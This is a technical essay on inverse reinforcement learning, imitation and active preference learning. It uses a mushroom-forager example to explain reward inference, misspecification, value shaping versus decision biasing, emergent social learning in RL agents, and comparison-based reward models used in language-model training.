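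The forager can't avoid this by leaving the range open, because the worst-case regret would then be infinite whatever they did. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the usual range, from −1 to 1 for every reward, has an unclear effect on worst-case methods. They also show that weighting all rewards in that range equally makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has watched the expert. They correct for this by changing the shape of the set of allowed reward functions, then derive a formula for the centroid, which is the average of those that fit the expert. Planning with this average gives the policy with the lowest average regret.

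This is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else. But a forager knows that some mushrooms kill and that no mushroom is good enough to make up for dying. They should build that knowledge into the set before averaging, even though they can't learn from any expert's picks exactly how low the reward for a deadly mushroom should be.

### Being wrong about the expert

So far, we have assumed that the forager knows how the expert's picks depend on the rewards. In reality, the forager is probably somewhat wrong about this. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. They set out to describe exactly which errors each model can tolerate.

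A wrong value for β can be fairly harmless. If the forager assumes β = 3 when it is really 1, and estimates all the weights freely, the weights come out a third as large but still rank every mushroom in the right order.

Misjudging the expert's patience is more serious. Suppose the expert at the fork has a discount factor of 0.2. The left path is worth only 1.6 to them, so they usually go right. A forager who knows what spotted red and solid green are worth, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, would conclude that spotted green is worth less than about 1.1, when it is worth 3.

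The forager can also be wrong about which options the expert had, and more watching can then make it more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a patch contains spotted green, solid red and striped blue mushrooms, but a log hides the spotted green one from the expert, who takes the solid red one. If the forager thinks the expert saw all three, this pick favours hypothesis B, that only patterns matter, over the true hypothesis A by about 2.5 to 1. After ten patches like this, the odds in favour of B are nearly 9,000 to 1.

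Researchers have tried to reduce such errors by adding known human biases, such as short-sighted planning, to the model, or by learning from data how people's behaviour depends on their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the second approach can't work from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. An expert who always takes the best mushroom might be trying to eat well and succeeding, or trying to poison themselves and always failing. Watching the expert in more woods doesn't help, because both explanations would fit their choices there too.

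Preferring the simplest explanation can't reliably identify what the expert wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs to any program for a sensible pair makes it describe a person who wants the opposite and does the opposite of what they want. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. A person who wants nothing and just follows the observed policy is also very simple to describe.

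Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to include people's biases in detail. This is a conjecture, which they support with examples from psychology. The argument about minus signs doesn't need it, only a reasonable choice of programming language. I find that argument convincing, but it applies only to a machine that assumes nothing about how people pursue their goals. Even a weak assumption, such as that people usually do better at getting what they want than at getting the opposite, would rule out the explanation that the expert is trying to poison themselves and keeps failing.

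To infer what a person wants from what they do, a machine has to assume something about how the two are related. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and they think people must share some of them, since people often agree on when somebody else is being irrational. It is still unclear which assumptions a machine needs. Noisy rationality, the assumption that people act rationally apart from random mistakes, is too strong, because people's mistakes are often systematic.

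The problem is worse for the household robot than for the forager. If an expert is still healthy a week after eating a mushroom, the forager has evidence that it is safe, regardless of what the expert wanted. The robot has no similar way to check what its owner wants, because anything the owner says about their wishes is more behaviour to interpret.

### Experts who are still learning

Most IRL methods assume that the expert's policy stays the same. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) find that people who are still learning can reveal more about their preferences than people who have finished learning.

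Suppose a person chooses between two actions, each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. A beginner who doesn't know the odds, gets an apple and repeats the action probably likes apples, while one who switches after getting an apple probably prefers bananas.

Watching an agent learn can even distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which lead to the same expert behaviour. Shaping changes the value of every option in a state by the same amount, but a learner notices the change only for options it has tried. Until it has tried them all, the change affects how it compares familiar options with untried ones. Giles and Chan simulated an environment with four reward functions that all led to the same settled behaviour. Watching a settled expert gave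 an observer no information about which reward function was the right one, but after 500 walks by a fairly reliable learner, an observer who modelled the learning correctly was almost certain.

In a more ordinary grid world with 25 possible reward functions, learners revealed more about the true one than settled experts did when both made many random errors, and less when both were reliable. But an observer who mistook one kind for the other gave the true reward function little more than the 4 per cent probability it would get from guessing, even after 181 walks. Getting the details of the learning process wrong usually did much less harm. These results come from simulated learners, and real beginners may learn in less predictable ways.

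An observer also has to keep the demonstrator's beliefs separate from its own. *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a model that, in simulations, infers facts about the task and the demonstrator, and can attribute beliefs to the demonstrator that the model doesn't share.

Researchers commonly let people practise before recording them, and Giles and Chan's results support this. A forager can't make a villager practise first, so they shouldn't treat the villager's first try of a striped blue mushroom as a recommendation. They will learn more from whether the villager ever takes another one.

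## Copying an expert without inferring the reward

An agent can avoid much of this guesswork by copying what the expert does without inferring what the expert wants. This requires no knowledge of how patient the expert is or how often they make mistakes, and it takes much less computation. But the agent learns less about why the expert's choices are good, so it may choose badly once the expert leaves, and it can't guard against an expert whose goals differ from its own.

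### Two ways to copy

An expert's pick can change what the forager does next or how much the forager values a mushroom. Decision biasing shifts the forager's choice towards the expert's action without changing the forager's value estimates. Value shaping raises the forager's estimate for the mushroom the expert took.

*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-line rule for each. Let d be the expert's choice, π(d) the forager's probability of making the same choice, Q(d) the forager's estimate of that choice's value, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the forager copies.

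Decision biasing: π(d) ← π(d) + α[1 − π(d)]

Value shaping: Q(d) ← Q(d) + α[1 − Q(d)]

The 1 in the second rule is the reward for a win in the experiments, where every outcome was +1 or −1. Value shaping therefore treats the expert's choice as if the forager had made it and won.

Suppose a patch holds a spotted red, a striped green and a solid blue mushroom. The forager knows nothing, so all three estimates are 0. It chooses in the noisily rational way with β = 1, so it has a one-third chance of picking each mushroom. The expert takes the spotted red one, and α is 0.3.

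| | Before | After decision biasing | After value shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for spotted red | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chance of picking spotted red now | 33% | 53% | 40% |
| Chance of picking each of the others now | 33% | 23% | 30% |
| Chance of picking spotted red in the same patch next week, without the expert | 33% | 33% | 40% |

Decision biasing has the larger effect at first, but that effect is gone a week later. The effect of value shaping lasts and builds up, with a second demonstration raising the estimate to 0.51 and a third to 0.66. The forager's own experience also changes this estimate, through Q(c) ← Q(c) + α[r − Q(c)], where c is the forager's choice and r is the reward. A forager who got sick from eating a spotted red mushroom would therefore be less inclined to follow the expert's example.

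Value shaping can teach the forager to choose well but leave them with poor estimates of the mushrooms' values. Suppose a perfect expert goes through all 84 patches once, breaking ties at random, while the forager watches and applies the rule each time.

| Mushroom | True worth | Times the expert takes it | Forager's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted green | +3 | 28 | 1.00 |
| Solid green | +2 | 21 | 1.00 |
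| Striped green and spotted red | +1 | about 12 each | 0.99 |
| Solid red | 0 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Spotted blue and striped red | −1 | about 2 each | 0.51 |
| Solid blue and striped blue | −2 and −3 | 0 | 0 |

A forager who always takes the mushroom with the highest estimate will now do as well as the expert in every patch. But these estimates reflect how often the expert took each mushroom. The spotted blue mushroom is harmful, but the forager rates it at 0.51 because the expert sometimes had nothing better to take. If the forager could also eat nothing, for a reward of 0, they would eat the spotted blue mushroom instead. Inferring rewards from the same picks would leave the zero point undetermined, whereas value shaping sets it incorrectly.

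### What is left when the expert goes

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of copying in a simulated foraging game. The game used a ten-by-ten grid with walls and four special squares, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points with some noise. The learner lost a point for each move that didn't earn a positive reward, and an episode ended after a positive reward or 40 moves. The learner spent ten episodes beside an expert and then ten alone. The expert had already practised in the same grid for 120 episodes.

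They tested six kinds of learner. Two learned alone, two used decision biasing, and two used value shaping. In each pair, one was model-free, meaning it stored only a value for each move from each square. The other was model-based. It also recorded where each move led, and it replayed remembered moves between real ones to improve its values.

On a grid, a learner who stands somewhere else can't just repeat the expert's move. The decision-biasing learners therefore mixed two policies,

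π = (1 − ω)π_own + ω π_social,

where π_social always takes the step that brings the learner closest to the expert, and ω sets how much weight it gets. In a mushroom patch, where the forager can simply take what the expert takes, this is the same rule as before with ω in place of α. The value-shaping learners added a fixed bonus κ to Q(s, a) whenever they saw the expert take action a in square s. Unlike the rule with α, this bonus has no ceiling, so only the learner's own experience can bring an inflated value back down.

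While the expert was present, all four copiers did better than the best lone learner. Both value shapers reached the expert's level and stayed there after the expert left. The performance of the model-free learner with decision biasing then fell sharply, to below that of the model-free learner that had never seen an expert. It had spent ten episodes following the expert along a few routes and had learned little about the rest of the grid. The model-based learner with decision biasing had also followed the expert, but it could use its map to plan again. It kept improving and ended up doing better than both value shapers.

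In a second experiment, Keßler and colleagues swapped the rewards of two of the special squares when the expert left. Nearly all the learners did worse at first, and the value shapers' bonuses now pointed partly to the wrong places. All three model-based learners recovered. A third experiment moved the starting squares instead. Most of the copiers did worse briefly and then recovered, but the performance of the model-free learner with decision biasing collapsed again.

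The collapse may partly reflect how the researchers set up the learners. They tuned the copiers to score well in the ten episodes with the expert, but tuned the lone learners on all twenty. A decision-biasing learner tuned for the episodes after the expert left might have followed the expert less closely. Tuning an agent only alongside an expert also does little to favour learning from experience. When the researchers tuned the copiers' learning rates this way, the rates came out so low that the copiers hardly learned from their own experience and did badly alone, so the researchers fixed those rates at the lone learners' values.

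The learners that recovered from the swap did so by going to the old square and finding a different reward there. At worst, they lost some points. If a good mushroom and a deadly one had changed places, the forager could have noticed only by eating, so a map of the woods wouldn't have helped. Keßler and colleagues also didn't test a learner that used inverse reinforcement learning, so their results show that simple copying can work well in such a grid, but not that it works as well as inference.

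### How people copy

Najar and colleagues ran two experiments, with 24 and 44 participants, to find out which of these rules people use. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols. In the first experiment, one symbol won a point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In the second, the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4. Between their own choices, participants saw what another player chose but not what that player won. They believed the other player was a fellow participant, but a computer made those choices, picking the better symbol either 80 or 20 per cent of the time.

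The researchers then fitted four models to each person's choices. One ignored the other player, one used decision biasing, one used value shaping, and one inferred the other player's preferences and leaned towards them. When the other player was skilled, value shaping best explained the choices of an estimated 90 per cent of participants in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. When the other player was unskilled, the model that ignored them fitted best.

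Some of the clearest evidence came from cases where participants made several choices in a row before seeing the other player again. The demonstration's influence carried over from the first of these choices to the next, as value shaping predicts. Under decision biasing, it should have affected the first choice more. The best-fitting version of value shaping also lowered the value of the symbol that the other player had rejected. In the patch above, this would reduce the forager's estimate for striped green to −0.3, even though it is worth the same as the spotted red mushroom that the expert took.

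Najar and colleagues again found that value shaping fit best overall in data from an earlier experiment with 302 participants, although it was the best model for only about half of them. In that experiment, the odds drifted over time and the demonstrations came from real people. The demonstrators differed less in skill, and participants copied the better one more only if they had seen the demonstrators' intelligence test scores.

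To explain how people could tell a skilled player from an unskilled one without seeing any winnings, the researchers proposed that trust grows with agreement. The strength of copying α starts at 0 and changes after each demonstration by

α ← α + m(τ − α),

where m is a learning rate, and τ is 1 if the other player chose what the learner currently thinks is best and 0 otherwise. Adding this rule improved the fit in both of the new experiments.

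It works because participants could compare the expert's choices with their own winnings. A forager who has never eaten a mushroom rates them all at 0, so whatever the expert takes is tied for best and counts as agreement. With m = 0.2, one demonstration raises trust, α, to 0.2 and the mushroom's estimated value to 0.2. The next time the expert takes that mushroom from the same patch, it is the forager's favourite, so trust rises again, even though the forager learned that preference from the expert. After three such picks, α is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.74, even if the mushroom is poisonous.

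### An expert who can eat what would kill the learner

Najar and colleagues told their participants that each symbol was worth the same to both players. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) studied what people do when a reward is worth different amounts to different people. They analysed data from 43 of the 50 people they recruited. Participants first ranked ten foods and then learned the tastes of two other players, one much like themselves and one very different. Participants believed the players were real, but both were simulated.

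Each player then chose among three slot machines that gave out the same three foods with different probabilities. Participants watched 100 choices and made 50 of their own, without seeing which foods came out. At the end, they would be given the food from one of their own choices to eat. Anyone who copied the player with different tastes would mostly win the food they liked least.

Participants generally avoided this. They chose the machine that was best for them about equally often after watching either player. The model that best explained their choices was a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It differs slightly from the usual form because participants already knew the other player's tastes and used that player's choices to infer which foods each machine contained. They could then choose a machine based on their own tastes.

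A simpler strategy would be to do the opposite of what a player with opposite tastes does. Collette and colleagues let their imitation model do this, but inference still explained people's behaviour better. The difference showed most clearly in how often people chose the middle machine. Doing the opposite would also mislead the forager if the expert shares their taste in colours and differs only about patterns, because the forager would then avoid green mushrooms as well.

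Inference didn't completely prevent bad choices. People picked their own worst machine more often after watching the player with different tastes than after watching the one with similar tastes. In the experiment, this meant getting a snack they didn't like.

The forager could lose more by copying an expert. Suppose all striped mushrooms contain a poison that would kill the forager, but the expert has built up a tolerance to it. The expert's rewards are still those in the original table. A perfect expert takes a striped mushroom in about 17 per cent of patches, usually a striped green one, so a forager who copies every pick has about a 15 per cent chance of surviving ten patches. That is better than the 2 per cent chance from picking at random, but the forager would probably expect much better odds from copying a perfect expert. Value shaping would not help either, because every striped green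 mushroom the expert eats raises the forager's estimate for that kind.

Knowing about the expert's tolerance only partly solves the problem. Suppose the forager wonders whether a certain mushroom is poisonous. If the expert is gathering poison for rats and values a poisonous mushroom at +2, they will take it from a patch with two worthless ones 79 per cent of the time, assuming β = 1. If it isn't poisonous and is worthless to them, they will take it 33 per cent of the time. Three such picks in a row multiply the odds that the mushroom is poisonous by about 13. But if the expert tolerates the poison and doesn't care about it, they will take the mushroom equally often either way, and the forager learns nothing about the danger. A forager who correctly infers this indifference will at least know that they still have to find out some other way. The participants in Collette's experiment could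 learn from someone with different tastes because that person had strong opinions about the same foods.

The two studies may seem to disagree about how people learn from others. Differences in taste between participants and the players they watched can't fully explain this, because Collette's participants seemed to use inference even with the player who shared their tastes. Najar and colleagues suggest that people infer when watching is their only source of information, as it was in Collette's experiment, and copy when they also receive their own rewards. This is plausible but untested, because no experiment here varied only that factor. If it's right, people use value shaping mostly when their own rewards can correct it.

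### Agents that discover copying for themselves

In all the models so far, somebody programmed the agent to copy. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent policies and values, have also tried putting an agent beside an expert and rewarding the agent only for its own success. The agent may learn to follow the expert if doing so earns it more reward.

Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) tried this in a small world of connected rooms in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*. The goal was in a random corner, and a teacher who knew where it was walked straight there. When the learner could see the whole map and the goal, the teacher made no difference to its final performance. When the goal was hidden, the learner discovered that the teacher's path revealed the goal's location, and it reached the goal in fewer steps. When the learner could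 see only its immediate surroundings, the teacher could help even if the learner was able to recognise a nearby goal.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) explains that reinforcement learning can't teach a learner to use an expert if the learner can see everything that determines its reward and stores a separate value for every situation. The expert's behaviour then adds nothing to what the learner already sees. To train a forager to copy villagers through reinforcement learning, a designer would have to change which mushrooms are good from one episode to the next. If green mushrooms were always good, the forager would eventually learn that for itself and ignore the villagers.

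*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) introduces a game called Goal Cycle, in which an agent has to visit three identical-looking tiles repeatedly in a certain order. The first tile always gives a reward of +1. After that, a correct tile gives +1 and a wrong one gives −1.5, so an agent that guesses the second tile loses 0.25 points on average. Guessing is still worthwhile, because with three tiles one guess reveals the order for the rest of the episode. But a beginner makes many mistakes and sees mainly the losses, and the agents that trained alone all learned to stop after the first tile.

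Standard agents that trained beside experts got stuck in the same way. The learning rule is part of the reason. A basic policy-gradient method changes the policy in the direction

Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Rₜ,

where Rₜ is the total reward that follows the action at time t. Suppose an agent must find a key to open a door, and it sees an expert do so but never reaches the goal itself. Every Rₜ is 0, so the sum is 0, and the agent learns nothing from what it saw.

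Ndousse and colleagues fixed this by giving the agent a second task, which was to predict what it would see next. Its training then also reduced the average prediction error,

(1/T) Σ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|,

where ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted view. An expert who walks to a tile changes what the learner sees, so the learner has to represent the expert's behaviour to predict well, even when no reward follows. Most of the five training runs with this addition ended up above the experts' own scores, though some runs failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and paid the penalties, and followed once the order was clear.

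When the researchers removed the penalty, the agents had no reason to rely on experts and learned to explore for themselves. This agrees with the finding that animals copy more when learning alone is dangerous. A designer who makes a training world harmless for safety's sake may therefore remove the agent's reason to learn from others.

Agents that had learned to follow experts could also use them in places the agents had never seen. Ndousse and colleagues moved these agents into a version with four tiles and into a maze, each with new experts. In both, they did better than agents that had trained alone and agents that had learned to imitate recorded behaviour. The result in the maze held even with two added companions that moved at random. The agents could judge each other's success more easily than a forager can usually judge a villager's, because every agent's colour changed from red to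 blue as it earned rewards and went back to red after a penalty.

In both projects, the learners became too dependent on the experts. When Borsa and colleagues removed the teacher, their agent waited in the starting room unless it could already see a goal. The agents in Goal Cycle first learned to manage alone, but after about 500,000 episodes with experts they lost this ability and stopped exploring whenever no expert was around. Ndousse and colleagues call this behavior safe but conservative. A forager among deadly mushrooms would do better to wait for a villager than to guess, but will go hungry if the villagers move away.

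The solution was to remove the expert for part of the training. Borsa and colleagues hid the expert a quarter of the time at first, then half, then three quarters and finally always. By the end, the agent could find the goals alone. Ndousse and colleagues switched one of their agents to training alone in 75 per cent of episodes and with experts in the other 25 per cent. It could still follow experts, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

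In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents without any recorded human data, and these agents could imitate a human in an unfamiliar situation. Their game, which the 2022 preprint describes in detail, was a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with hills and obstacles. An agent earned +1 for a correct goal and −1 for a wrong one. Each set of goals had two correct orders, one the reverse of the other, so an agent's chance of guessing a correct order was one in three with four goals and one in twelve with five.

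Besides a neural network, the agents needed several things in order to learn to copy:

- a memory
- an expert in the training world
- training in which the expert sometimes disappeared partway through an episode
- a push to pay attention to the expert, which came from having to predict where the expert was
- training tasks that varied more and more widely

The agents then followed an expert around a new course and kept repeating the route long after the expert had gone. The expert showed only one of two equally good orders, and the agents consistently preferred that one. An agent that had worked out the route alone would have had no reason to prefer it, so this preference was evidence that the agents had learned from the expert.

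This kind of copying is better than following because the agent remembers what it has seen and doesn't need the expert for every step. However, in the main experiments of all three projects, the experts had the same goal as the learner. Borsa and colleagues only did a preliminary study of a teacher with an opposed goal. Ndousse and colleagues left different goals to future work, though they point out that a learner can stop following an expert if this leads to low rewards. That only works if the learner survives the low rewards.

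### An open world in which experts made no difference

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested agents in a much richer game. Their world, Multi-Agent Craftax, resembles Minecraft. Agents gather food and wood, make tools, fight zombies and try to complete as many as possible of 22 achievements. To measure how much an expert helped, the researchers adapted a score from Bhoopchand and colleagues,

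CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's average number of achievements. A_full is the learner's average when it could see the expert throughout, A_half is its average when the expert disappeared from view after 50 steps, and A_solo is its average when it never saw the expert. The expert was still present when the learner couldn't see it, so every learner could use tools the expert had left behind. A score of 0 means seeing the expert made no difference.

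| | Without the prediction task | With the prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert visible throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Expert visible for 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Expert never visible | 15.44 | 15.44 (same baseline) |
| Transmission score | −0.056 ± 0.083 | −0.010 ± 0.080 |

Neither score differs clearly from 0. The paper's caption swaps the two scores, but the main text and the formula both match the table above. For example, without the prediction task, the learner lost 1 achievement in the first case and 0.76 in the second. Half of the total, 1.76, divided by the expert's 15.84 is 0.056.

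Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods give agents little ability to learn from experts in such a world. They suspect that the agents spent too little time near each other. When the researchers rewarded agents for staying close, the agents did so but completed fewer achievements. Following someone takes time away from gathering and exploring, and an agent that can't yet learn much from what it sees gains little by following.

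The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expert was only slightly better than a learner that never saw it, completing 15.84 achievements to the learner's 15.44. Even if seeing the expert had raised the learner to the expert's level, the transmission score would have been only 0.025, far too small to detect with an uncertainty of 0.08. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, agents got stuck at one tile unless they learned from somebody. The open-world test still shows that a method used successfully in a small game brought no visible benefit in a larger one. A fairer test would use an expert who is far better than the lone learner, or measure how quickly the learner improves.

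The agents did benefit from each other in a less direct way. In groups without an expert, when an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it over 90 per cent of the time. A forager might similarly benefit from a path that villagers have cleared, even if he knows nothing about their taste in mushrooms.

### Choosing between copying and inferring

The choice between copying an expert and inferring its reward depends mostly on whether the learner has the same reward. If it does, copying is a reasonable start. If it doesn't, the learner should infer the expert's reward, provided it knows how the two rewards differ and the expert cares about the things that matter to the learner. A forager who suspects that an expert's reward differs from their own, but doesn't know how, shouldn't rely on either method for anything that might be deadly. A household robot serves its owner's tastes,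 so the only possible objection to copying the owner is that their abilities differ. For example, the owner may safely carry a pan of hot oil in a way that the robot can't.

The choice of method also depends on how many unfamiliar options the learner will face. Simple value shaping only raises the value of the kinds of mushroom that the expert took. If there are a thousand kinds, the forager would have to wait a long time to see them all, whereas reward inference uses features to estimate the value of unseen kinds. A designer could let the forager divide the bonus among a mushroom's features, but this is crude. If the expert takes a spotted red mushroom and the forager credits half of the 0.3 bonus to spots, the forager will also value spotted blue mushrooms slightly more, even though they are harmful.

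Copying is safer than inferring the reward when nobody understands how the expert makes decisions. The forager who inferred the reward went wrong because the log hid a spotted green mushroom from the expert. A forager who copied the expert would only come to value solid red mushrooms more, and those are harmless. A copier repeats the expert's mistakes, but someone who misinterprets the expert's choices can do things the expert would never do.

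If the expert will leave, decision biasing is a poor choice unless the learner also builds a model of its surroundings. With value shaping, the learner keeps what the expert taught it, and the designer can check that it can act without the expert by removing the expert for some of the training. Saving computation is a good reason to copy only when inferring the reward requires a new plan for each candidate reward, as on a large map. In the mushroom patches, inference takes so little computation that it shouldn't affect the choice.

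A forager can also combine copying with reward inference, using copying only to decide what is safe to eat. They might eat only the kinds of food they have seen people with similar bodies eat without getting sick, and choose among those by inferred reward. An error in the inferred rewards would then leave them with a worse meal.

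## Asking the expert, and learning from deliberate demonstrations

Whether a forager copies an expert or infers the expert's reward, they can learn only from the patches the expert visits. Active preference learning removes this limit by letting the forager ask questions. The forager can hold out two mushrooms, ask which one the expert would rather have, and use the answer to update their beliefs about the rewards. The calculation is the same as for a patch, except that there are only two mushrooms and the forager chooses them. The forager can learn this way without anyone eating a mushroom, and can use a picture to ask about a kind that doesn't grow nearby.

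*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a learner that picks pairs of previously recorded trajectories and asks a person which is better, without running any new trials in the environment.

### Choosing the question

Some questions are much more useful than others. Suppose the forager finds the two earlier hypotheses, A (the true weights) and B (only the pattern counts), equally plausible, and the expert has β = 1.

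| Question | Chance of preferring the first under A | Chance of preferring the first under B | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped green or spotted blue? | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.66 bits |
| Striped green or spotted red? | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 bits |
| Spotted green or striped green? | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.03 bits |

One bit would be enough to settle which of the two hypotheses is true. The third question is nearly useless because the expert would probably give the same answer under both. The second is better, but under A the two mushrooms are worth the same, so the expert would choose between them at random. If the expert names the spotted red one, the forager will put B at 66 per cent. The first question avoids both problems. If the expert prefers the striped green mushroom to the spotted blue one, the forager will put A at 98 per cent.

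Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, calculate the expected information from a question Q as

I(Q) = H(answer) − average over hypotheses of H(answer | hypothesis),

where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the expert will say. The second is the expert's own uncertainty, which remains even if the learner knows the reward function. For the first question in the table, this gives 0.99 − 0.33 = 0.66. None of the 36 possible pairs of mushrooms does better, and a pair chosen at random gives only 0.15 bits on average.

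Volume removal, a popular older method, chooses each question to rule out as many reward functions as possible. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this method's own standard, no question is better than one with two identical options. The learner can't predict the answer to such a question, but it would learn nothing from it. In practice the method usually finds better questions than this, but they can still be hard to answer. For example, a household robot learning how fast to move might ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

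In four simulated tasks, choosing questions by expected information led to faster learning than volume removal. The researchers then tested both methods with people, 15 using two of the simulations and 12 using a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. They found the information-based questions easier, and in the two simulations they also preferred the resulting behaviour. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a learner can ask easier questions without learning more slowly.

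Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking. The learner takes the information it expects from each question, subtracts a penalty for burdens such as the expert's time, and stops when the result is negative for every question. Once the forager gives A a probability of 98 per cent, it can expect no more than about 0.06 bits from any remaining question. If the penalty for the expert's time is 0.1 bits per question, the forager should stop.

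This is sensible for a robot learning how fast to move. But if acting on A when B is true could kill the forager, a 2 per cent doubt may justify many more questions. The formula measures only information, in bits, and ignores how harmful an error would be, so the designer has to account for the danger when setting the penalty for each question.

The formula can also favour questions about differences that don't matter. A forager who lives where every mushroom is spotted doesn't need to know the value of stripes, but a question about stripes may still score well. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) changes the goal from identifying every weight to learning the reward only as far as it affects behaviour, for instance how it ranks the options. This method beat ordinary information gain on a synthetic task, a simulated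 assistive robot task that required transferring what was learned to a new setting, and a language task with real data.

Comparisons between two mushrooms, like picks from a patch, don't show whether either one is edible, so the forager should sometimes ask the expert to choose between a mushroom and nothing.

### Comparisons in language-model training

Comparisons are a standard part of how developers train language models. The usual procedure has three steps.

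1. People, or sometimes another language model, see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better.
2. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
3. They use reinforcement learning to make the language model give answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

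The second step normally assumes that a person prefers the first answer with probability

exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This is the 1952 Bradley–Terry model. It describes a noisily rational expert choosing between two options, with β = 1. Some developers skip the separate reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answers. For mathematics and programming, they can often use an automatic check of the answer as the reward instead.

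As with the forager, the reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt wouldn't change any of the comparisons, so a high score means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not necessarily that it is good.

Choosing questions by expected information is harder for a neural network than for a forager with two hypotheses, because the network can represent too many reward functions to list. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which samples plausible neural-network reward models. The learner can then estimate how informative a question would be from how much the samples disagree about the answer.

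### One formula for many kinds of feedback

An expert may reveal something about the rewards without answering a question or picking a mushroom, for example by grabbing the forager's hand. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all such behaviour as a noisily rational choice from a set of options. If C is that set, the probability that the person chooses option c is

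P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[r(ψ(c′))]),

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. The function ψ, which they call the grounding, translates an option into something the learner could do. It is necessary because a reward function can score eating a mushroom but not grabbing a hand. The E takes an average when an option corresponds to several possible behaviours.

To use the formula, the learner has to specify the options and what each one stands for. Here are two examples.

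| | Comparing two mushrooms | Stopping the forager's hand |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The first mushroom or the second | Stop the forager or do nothing |
| What they stand for | Getting that mushroom | Stop: the forager eats nothing. Do nothing: the forager eats the mushroom |
| Probability | First: exp(βR₁)/(exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)) | Stop: 1/(1 + exp(βR)) |

The second example adapts one from Jeon and colleagues, in which a person switches off a robot. The robot should learn that what it was about to do was worse than stopping, and avoid it in future. If β = 1 and eating nothing is worth 0, the expert would stop the forager from eating a mushroom worth −3 about 95 per cent of the time and one worth +3 about 5 per cent of the time. The expert is therefore about 20 times as likely to grab the forager's hand if the mushroom is worth −3 as if it is worth +3.

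If the expert does nothing, the odds are 20 to 1 the other way. Relying on those odds is dangerous if the expert was looking elsewhere, because then they had no choice to make and their silence isn't evidence of anything. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can easily be wrong when it has to guess which options the expert had.

A learner can apply the same reasoning to what people did before it arrived. If a carpet lies across the shortest route and has no footprints on it, a robot can infer that people have avoided walking on it. A forager might draw a similar conclusion from a large patch of untouched mushrooms beside a busy path.

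The learner can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided each depends only on the reward and not on the others. It can also choose which kind to ask for by comparing how much information it expects from each. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later. That makes sense because a demonstration is a choice among a great many possible behaviours, so it can rule out many reward functions at once. A comparison can then target whatever doubt remains. The method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) follows the same order, starting with passive demonstrations and then asking the person to choose between options.

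### Teaching by example

An expert who knows that somebody is watching may choose differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of someone who cooks a chicken in front of a beginner and makes a point of washing their hands where the beginner can see it. To model this, the researchers start with an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. The teacher predicts what this observer would conclude from each possible demonstration d and chooses with probability

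P(d | R) = P_observer(R | d)^α / Σ P_observer(R | d′)^α,

where R is the true reward function, the sum runs over all demonstrations d′, and a higher α means a more selective teacher. To teach "even numbers", the teacher would rather show 2, 18 and 202 than 2, 2 and 2. Both sets fit, but the second might suggest that the concept is "the number 2".

The patch that misled the forager earlier holds a spotted red, a striped green and a solid blue mushroom, and A is true. An expert who just wants to eat is equally likely to take the spotted red or the striped green one, since both are worth +1. But a teacher with α = 4 takes the striped green one 98 per cent of the time, because the forager can learn that colour matters only from that pick.

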